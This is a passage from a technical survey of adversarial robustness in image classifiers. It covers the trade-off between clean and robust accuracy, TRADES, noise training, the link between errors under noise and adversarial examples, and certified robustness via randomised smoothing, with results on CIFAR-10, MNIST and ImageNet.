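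The ceiling is much less certain than the short-range predictions. It is an extrapolation to perfect images and unlimited size, and no generator in the study had an F below 1.65. Another formula the researchers fitted to similar data has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. All the networks were of one type and trained in one way, so a different method could have a different ceiling.

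### Are the remaining images still recognisable?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images for which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The three were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images.

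The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. Other invalid images showed no clear object.

These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person would no longer give them the original label. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a change of 8/255 preserves the correct label when the attack targets a highly robust network. Such a network responds to patterns that people also see, so an attack has to change those patterns. Attacks may also change the correct label during training. In one case, a ten-step PGD attack of the kind used in training made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, although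 its label remained "horse". This is some evidence that adversarial training creates its own label noise.

People could still recognise 1,902 (72%) of the images that the network misclassified, so invalid images account for only a minority of its errors. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the estimates assume they would have correctly labelled every image the network got right. Under that assumption, their accuracy on the full test set averages 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for the ceiling, but it could be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on attacks against one network, and attacks on a more robust one might produce more invalid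 images.

### Beyond CIFAR-10

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This improved adversarial training on several datasets, beyond the benefit of generated images alone. The public leaderboard, RobustBench, is less current. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it were all published between 2018 and 2024, so the 73.71% from 2024 may no longer be the best result.

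Generated images have helped much less on ImageNet. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues added them to a ResNet-152's training data and raised its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 68.8%. More recent robust networks for ImageNet rely on newer designs and longer training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes robust versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and Swin-L, a large vision transformer, both trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation. In February 2025, these two networks, their smaller variants and three models built on them made up seven of the top 24 ImageNet entries on RobustBench at 4/255.

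Robust training can also begin on one dataset and continue on another. Carmon and colleagues cite a 2019 network that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained adversarially on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 57.4%, a few points below what self-training achieved with images chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. A PGD attack with 1,000 restarts, run on a tenth of the test set, lowered the network's robust accuracy to 52.9%.

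## What adversarial training does to ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than standard ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, whereas standard networks reach about 95%. This loss is a difference between the clean accuracies of two networks, so it isn't one of the three gaps.

Researchers had hoped that adversarial training would improve ordinary accuracy. Classifiers usually improve when their training set includes shifted, flipped or cropped copies of each image, a technique called data augmentation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the ultimate form of data augmentation. An attack finds the altered copy of an image that most confuses the network, so training on that copy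 should help the most.

### Early gains on handwritten digits

The first results were weak evidence that training on adversarial images improves ordinary accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with a pool of adversarial examples mixed in, regularly replacing some of them with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. However, the error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help much more than perturbing the images.

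Goodfellow and colleagues altered only the images. Their loss gives equal weight to each training image and to a copy altered by one gradient-sign step:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 reduced the MNIST test error of a network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten images in a test set of 10,000. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network's layers from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its average test error over five runs was 0.782%. In this case, adversarial training reduced ordinary overfitting, but they warned that it makes the problem worse when a model already struggles to fit its training data.

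### More images turn the gain into a loss

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on varying numbers of images. With few MNIST images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images. As they added training images, this gain shrank and eventually became a loss. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the initial gain was smaller.

Adversarial training may improve ordinary accuracy when the training set is too small to contain enough information for a good classifier, because it teaches the network to ignore small changes. With more images, it may reduce accuracy by preventing the network from using weak but useful patterns that a standard network can learn.

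On the full training sets, clean accuracy fell as the budget rose. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured at the budget used in training. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 92.20% and a robust accuracy below 1% at all three budgets.

| Budget | Clean accuracy, all training images attacked | Robust accuracy, all attacked | Clean accuracy, half attacked | Robust accuracy, half attacked |
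|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Adversarial training at 8/255 reduced clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Leaving half of each training batch unaltered recovered 5.2 of these points, so the absence of ordinary images in training explains only part of the loss. This change also reduced robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

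*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar loss on ImageNet, where adversarial training with one-step attacks reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.84% to 71.52%. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures but intact outlines, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one (11.08% against 6.90%). Adversarial training apparently made the network rely less on fine texture, which is easy to manipulate but helps to classify ordinary photographs.

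### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can avoid the loss. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Let d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for the highest clean accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

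An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, about 0.11, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their means from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the other class's weak features, and their average gives the correct label only 0.1% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change this small can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19% against this attack. Let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose first feature is right, and B its error rate on ordinary inputs whose first feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. A clean accuracy of at least 99% means:

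0.95A + 0.05B ≤ 0.01

Now consider an attacked input of class +1 whose first feature is right. Its first feature indicates +1, but its weak features look like those of class −1. An ordinary input of class −1 with a wrong first feature looks exactly the same. To classify the attacked input correctly, the classifier must answer +1, which would be a mistake on the ordinary input. The classifier is therefore right on attacked inputs of this kind only as often as it is wrong on the ordinary ones, which is B. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs whose first feature is wrong is A. This gives:

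robust accuracy ≤ 0.95B + 0.05A ≤ 19 × (0.05B + 0.95A) ≤ 19 × 0.01 = 19%

A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. If clean accuracy is 96%, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points, to 19% or less.

This limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the problem, so unlimited data would not help, and the vulnerability isn't overfitting. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough data makes a classifier both accurate and robust.

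In a typical attacked input in this problem, the first feature favours the true class by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour the wrong class by about 66 million to 1, so even someone who knew exactly how the data arise would choose the wrong class. By contrast, people usually still see the original class in a photograph altered by 8/255, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs exists.

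Tsipras and colleagues question whether human vision shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. On some benchmarks, people are less accurate than networks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from such features and would lose it in adversarial training.

### Splitting robust error in two

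Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed the training method TRADES to control the balance between accuracy and robustness. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an alteration within the budget could push across a decision boundary. On test images, boundary error equals the gap between ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy.

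The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error. Here f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities for image x, and x′ is an altered copy within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for an image and its outputs for the altered copy that changes them most, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. Unlike the loss in ordinary adversarial training, this term doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

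The weight 1/λ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of 1/λ and measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy–robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8 points |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3 points |
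| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.2 points |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1 points |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2. The gap between the two accuracies then narrows mainly because clean accuracy falls, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

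Zhang and colleagues also give an extreme example of this conflict. They divide a line into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. Because the two classes touch, every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so a classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a higher natural error, 50%, but its robust error is also 50%.

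### Do real classes lie far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reject the premise that real image classes touch or overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If images of different classes always lie at least twice the largest allowed perturbation apart, some classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

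| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by about 54 steps out of 255 in at least one pixel value. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates, at least one of which had conflicting labels.

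The proof describes a classifier that measures the distance from an image to the set of all possible images of each class and chooses the nearest class. A cat picture is at distance zero from the set of cats and at least 2ε from the set of dogs. After a change of less than ε, the picture is still less than ε from the cats and more than ε from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training and TRADES left large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both unaltered and attacked images. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed both gaps and raised test accuracy on both kinds of image. This suggests that ordinary overfitting causes part of the lost accuracy on unaltered images, since the loss appears as a larger gap between training and test accuracy on those images.

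Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowledge of every possible image of each class, but a learner has only a sample. They acknowledge that distances within a dataset do not guarantee the same separation among all possible images. Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning method achieves 100% clean accuracy on all of them, but every learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over the problems, is below 51%. One fragile feature gives the label in the same way in every problem, while the rule linking the robust features to the label varies. A learner can therefore use the fragile feature immediately but has too few examples to discover the robust rule.

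### A loss caused by limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images because there are too few training images. They reject two premises behind earlier explanations, either of which would make the loss persist even with unlimited data. The first is that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, which they consider false because people are both. The second is that networks can't represent such a classifier, which seems unlikely because networks can fit even random labels.

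In one experiment on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled training images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images but reduced it with more. Differences between the datasets may explain the conflicting results. Neither experiment shows what would happen with unlimited data, because both stop at the size of the existing training sets.

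A small example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows how correct extra data can make predictions worse. Suppose a linear rule has three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 1), and the labels contain no noise. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many sets of weights fit this input, and the learner chooses the shortest, (0, 0, 1). If a second input, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct label, 1, the shortest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½.

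If the second feature of new inputs varies much more than the first, the new weights predict worse. With a variance of 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. The extra input gives correct information, but two inputs can't determine three weights, and the preference for short weights leads to a worse choice among those that fit. With enough different inputs, all three weights would be exact. In adversarial training, the altered copies similarly add correct information close to each training image, but fitting them may change the network's answers elsewhere.

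Unlabelled images can counteract this loss of ordinary accuracy. In the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, a standard network labels these images and the robust network trains on them, which keeps its answers close to the standard network's. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, this method achieves the lowest possible robust error without raising ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, it gave lower ordinary and robust error than adversarial training alone, whatever the number of labelled images, and helped most when there were few. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training mostly eliminated the loss in an artificial problem.

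Extra training images only partly eliminate the loss of clean accuracy in real networks. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network, trained without extra images, had a clean accuracy 10.4 points below the 95.29% of a standard network of the same design. When Carmon and colleagues used extra images for both standard training and robust self-training, the gap was 6.7 points. The comparison suggests that the extra images recovered about a third of the loss, although the two studies used somewhat different networks.

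### Are more accurate networks more fragile?

The trade-off might also appear between network designs. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks and measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. Smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate networks, and the size needed fell linearly as the logarithm of the error rate fell. A network's design affected its robustness more than its size did, and among networks of similar design, greater depth slightly improved robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

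*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) points out that the overall trend did not depend much on the attack and that networks from the same design family had similar robustness. The 18 networks therefore provide fewer than 18 independent comparisons. All 18 had also received standard training, which leaves almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets, so the study compares networks that are all fragile to differing degrees.

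Adversarial training can reverse which of two networks is more robust. Itazuri and colleagues compared AlexNet with the more accurate ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After standard training, ResNet-50 withstood 0.78% of attacks at a perturbation limit of 0.005, while AlexNet withstood 2.48%. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 withstood 81.25% and AlexNet 71.55%.

More recent results on CIFAR-10 also show accuracy and robustness rising together. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 82.92% and a robust accuracy of 46.74% under AutoAttack, while the larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% and 50.96%. A better network can therefore improve both, although within a single design, a larger perturbation budget or a heavier robustness term usually forces a trade-off between them.

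### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Virtual adversarial training uses perturbations to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the small perturbation that most changes the network's class probabilities, and penalise that change. Like the second term of TRADES, this penalty doesn't need the image's label.

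The usual gradient can't find this perturbation. The difference between the network's outputs for an image and its altered copy has its minimum, zero, when the two are identical, so its gradient there is also zero. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the method instead uses second derivatives, which show the direction in which the difference grows fastest. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a later paper by Miyato and colleagues, estimating the penalty's gradient takes at most two forward and backward passes through the network.

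In 2015, the method outperformed all but one competitor on MNIST, both with all the labels and with only some of them. By 2017, an extended version gave the best results at the time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 when many training images had no labels. The results with few labels fit Tsipras and colleagues' finding that learning to ignore small changes helps most when data are scarce.

AdvProp raises clean accuracy even on the full ImageNet training set. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, present it as a way to prevent overfitting. It modifies batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its values according to their average and spread across a batch of images. Adversarial images have different statistics from ordinary ones, so a normalisation layer shared by both would use a mixture of the two. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for adversarial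 images and shares the rest of the network. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the extra layers are used only during training.

AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network of the time, by 0.7 points. Accuracy rose more on harder versions of the test, by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions, and by 4.8 points on pictures with altered textures. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra training images. Larger networks benefited more, which is consistent with AdvProp reducing overfitting.

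When Tsipras and colleagues mixed ordinary and adversarial images in each batch, clean accuracy still fell. AdvProp's separate normalisation may explain why its result was different, although the networks, images and budgets also differed. However, AdvProp is designed to raise clean accuracy, and its gains on corrupted images don't show that a network can withstand deliberate attacks. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp significantly increases the computation needed for training, and that shortening the training to compensate severely reduces accuracy.

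### A smaller trade-off in 2026

Wang and colleagues claim to improve clean and robust accuracy together. They studied borderline images, which a network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify with a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness and, at a suitable attack strength, improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

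Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It also adds a penalty that encourages the network's output to change gradually between altered images. To compute this penalty, RAAT makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's prediction for this blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack.

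With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached a clean accuracy of 83.69% and a robust accuracy of 47.94% under AutoAttack, which are 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. It beat the best earlier method that Wang and colleagues reran by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs. On a similar network, a version of RAAT with other recent improvements reached 82.76% and 51.65%, compared with 82.27% and 50.75% for a method from 2025.

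These gains are small compared with the loss of clean accuracy, which is still more than ten points, assuming standard training would give these networks about 95%. RAAT also barely narrows the gap between accuracy and robustness, which is 35.8 points, compared with 36.2 for ordinary adversarial training.

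## Training with random noise and other smoothing

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every image at every update. Adding random noise to the training images is much cheaper, and it might also teach a network that small changes don't affect the label. Researchers often call this smoothing, but they use the word for other methods too:

- Noise training adds random noise to the training images and keeps their labels.
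- Label smoothing makes each training label slightly less certain, and mixup blends pairs of images together with their labels.
- Randomised smoothing adds noise when the classifier is in use. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.

### Noise instead of attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training on MNIST as a control for adversarial training. They trained one network on images with every pixel shifted at random by either +ε or −ε, and another on images with every pixel shifted by a random amount between −ε and +ε. The table gives error rates on images altered by one gradient-sign step.

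| Training | Error rate under the one-step attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% |
| Noise of +ε or −ε | 86.2% |
| Noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Noise training was therefore almost useless. The 17.9% for adversarial training applies only to the one-step attack, and PGD would probably raise it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random shifts largely cancel out, so noise often leaves the loss unchanged or even lowers it. For small noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel, the average training loss is roughly:

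L(x) + (σ²/2) · Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

This formula doesn't contain the gradient, whereas an attack raises the loss by about ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|. Suppose a two-class network adds up 784 pixels with equal weight, and an attack lowers the correct class's lead by 10. Randomly shifting each pixel by +ε or −ε then raises the loss, on average, by less than 1% of what the attack adds, so training on these shifts does little to change the network.

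Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, found a similar difference on CIFAR-10. They split the dataset into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network on each. In the median problem, attacks fooled the network on 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to five times as long as the successful attack. For about 97% of the images, none of the 2,000 changed the label. With perturbations up to ten times as long, at least one changed the label for 41% of the images.

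They then added noise during training. Even large noise did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

### What errors under noise reveal about attacks

Random noise can still help estimate how close a harmful perturbation is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and ordinary errors on noisy images have the same source. Any classifier that makes mistakes under noise has a region of misclassified images nearby, and an attack finds the closest part of it.

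Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. Noise moves the image in every direction, but only the movement towards the boundary matters. That movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, then:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise typically has length σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. A network can therefore classify an ImageNet image correctly after 99% of random changes of length 39 and still misclassify it after a chosen change of length 0.23.

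Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks with standard training and noise training on both datasets, and on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified image. Most distances were close to the formula's predictions. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' errors under noise would suggest, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

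The formula is less reliable for individual images. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Sutton and colleagues' results are also compatible with a roughly flat boundary. If random noise ten times as long as the attack changes a CIFAR-10 label once in 2,000 draws, the formula puts the boundary about 0.6 times the attack's length from the image. The attack may not have found the shortest harmful perturbation, so the agreement could be better or worse than this suggests.

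### Where the flat-boundary assumption fails

Adversarial training can make a network more robust than its errors under noise suggest. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with boundaries further away than predicted. On MNIST, the formula failed completely. An adversarially trained network was more robust to small attacks than a standard one but less accurate under noise:

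| MNIST test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random black and white specks | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The adversarially trained network apparently rounds pixels towards black or white, and a large random change can push a pixel past the rounding threshold. Such a network has a strongly curved decision boundary, and being robust to small ℓ∞ attacks doesn't show that it is robust to other changes.

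Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ < ½ of an image's noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. The theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies, however, so a classifier could still be robust around the original photograph while making many errors under heavy noise.

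Testing a classifier on noisy images can also help expose a false defence. Several published ImageNet defences had seemed robust only because they hid useful gradients from attacks. Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, which is much easier to measure than robust accuracy.

### Noise training and the three gaps

Noise training narrows the standard generalisation gap, but not by improving accuracy on new images. Ford and colleagues trained the same ImageNet network with different amounts of noise and then tested it on unaltered images:

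| Training noise, σ | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Standard generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 points |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 14.7 points |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 13.5 points |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 12.2 points |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank because training accuracy fell about twice as much as test accuracy. The network fit its training images less well without getting better at recognising new ones.

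Networks can also overfit to noisy images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. Ford and colleagues compare this with the robust generalisation gap that Schmidt and colleagues found after adversarial training.

Noise training has little effect on the gap between accuracy and robustness. Ford and colleagues report a moderate improvement in robustness, though less than from adversarial training, while the MNIST and two-class CIFAR-10 experiments showed little or none. The reason may be that, under the flat-boundary formula, a network with an error rate of only 1% at σ = 0.1 still has a boundary 0.23 from the image, within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

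The benefits of training with noise may not extend to other kinds of change either. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, a standard network was 85.7% accurate, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with noise of up to σ = 0.1 only 19.4%. On ImageNet, a noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the noisy images were also JPEG-compressed, although the compression is hard to see.

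### A guarantee from a majority vote

Randomised smoothing uses random noise much more effectively. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to assign after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value in x.

Suppose f labels at least a share p of these copies "cat", with p above one half. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. Since the two clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ, most of the votes can't change. The guarantee comes from finding the base classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes:

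1. Compare how often a particular noisy image z appears before and after the attack. The ratio of the two densities is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)), so images further in the direction of δ become more common and those in the opposite direction become rarer.
2. The worst base classifier with a "cat" share of p assigns that label to the images that become rarest. These are all the images on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
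3. Before the attack, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. The attack moves the centre towards it by ‖δ‖, so the "cat" share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other class can then win the vote.

The label of g therefore cannot change for any perturbation shorter than:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, R rises to about 1.16.

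This is the same formula as for a flat boundary, with μ = 1 − p, but it now gives a guarantee about the vote. Ford and colleagues estimated how close an ordinary network's boundary is, and the estimate could be wrong if the boundary curved. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so any other shape leaves g at least as robust. The base classifier may still change its label under a tiny perturbation.

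Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest ℓ2 radius anyone can certify from p and σ alone, if the remaining votes might all go to a single rival class. But the true safe distance for a particular network may be much greater than R.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can run a neural network on every possible noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues estimate p from a sample. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share. From that estimate they compute a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the bound is at most one half, the method abstains. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

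The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence bound on p is only about 0.99993, which gives R ≈ 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, the method can't certify a radius above about 0.95. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. This is a problem for methods that search for adversarial examples using noise about as large as the adversarial perturbations, but randomised smoothing doesn't need to find adversarial examples. In the example with R = 0.64, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, much larger than R, and the formula for R doesn't include the number of pixels.

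### What the radius means for each pixel

The guarantee covers ℓ2 changes, while robustness tests usually use an ℓ∞ budget. A change of ε in each of d values has ℓ2 length ε√d, so a guarantee with ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d.

For R = 0.64, this gives:

- about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, where √3,072 is about 55
- about 0.4/255 for an ImageNet image, where √150,528 is about 388

The ImageNet figure is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The classifier can still withstand visible changes to a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

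Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. Guaranteeing the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would take a radius of about 1.74, and the best classifier in the 2019 study had a certified accuracy of only 14% at a radius of 1.5. Adversarial training does much better on this kind of budget, with measured robust accuracies above 70%, but it provides no guarantee.

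Higher resolution doesn't increase the guaranteed change per pixel. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified ℓ2 radius, because a classifier can average each block of four pixels and so tolerate twice as much noise. But the guarantee per pixel is the radius divided by √d, which also doubles.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Noise training is important for randomised smoothing because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, where clean accuracy is the accuracy of the vote on unaltered images.

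| Noise, σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 0.25 | Certified at ℓ2 0.5 | Certified at ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

At σ = 0.25, the vote narrows the accuracy–robustness gap at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to at most 35 points, compared with about 95 points for a standard network. However, clean accuracy is also about 18 points lower.

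On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, who first proposed the method as a provable defence, had reached 16% with a weaker guarantee.

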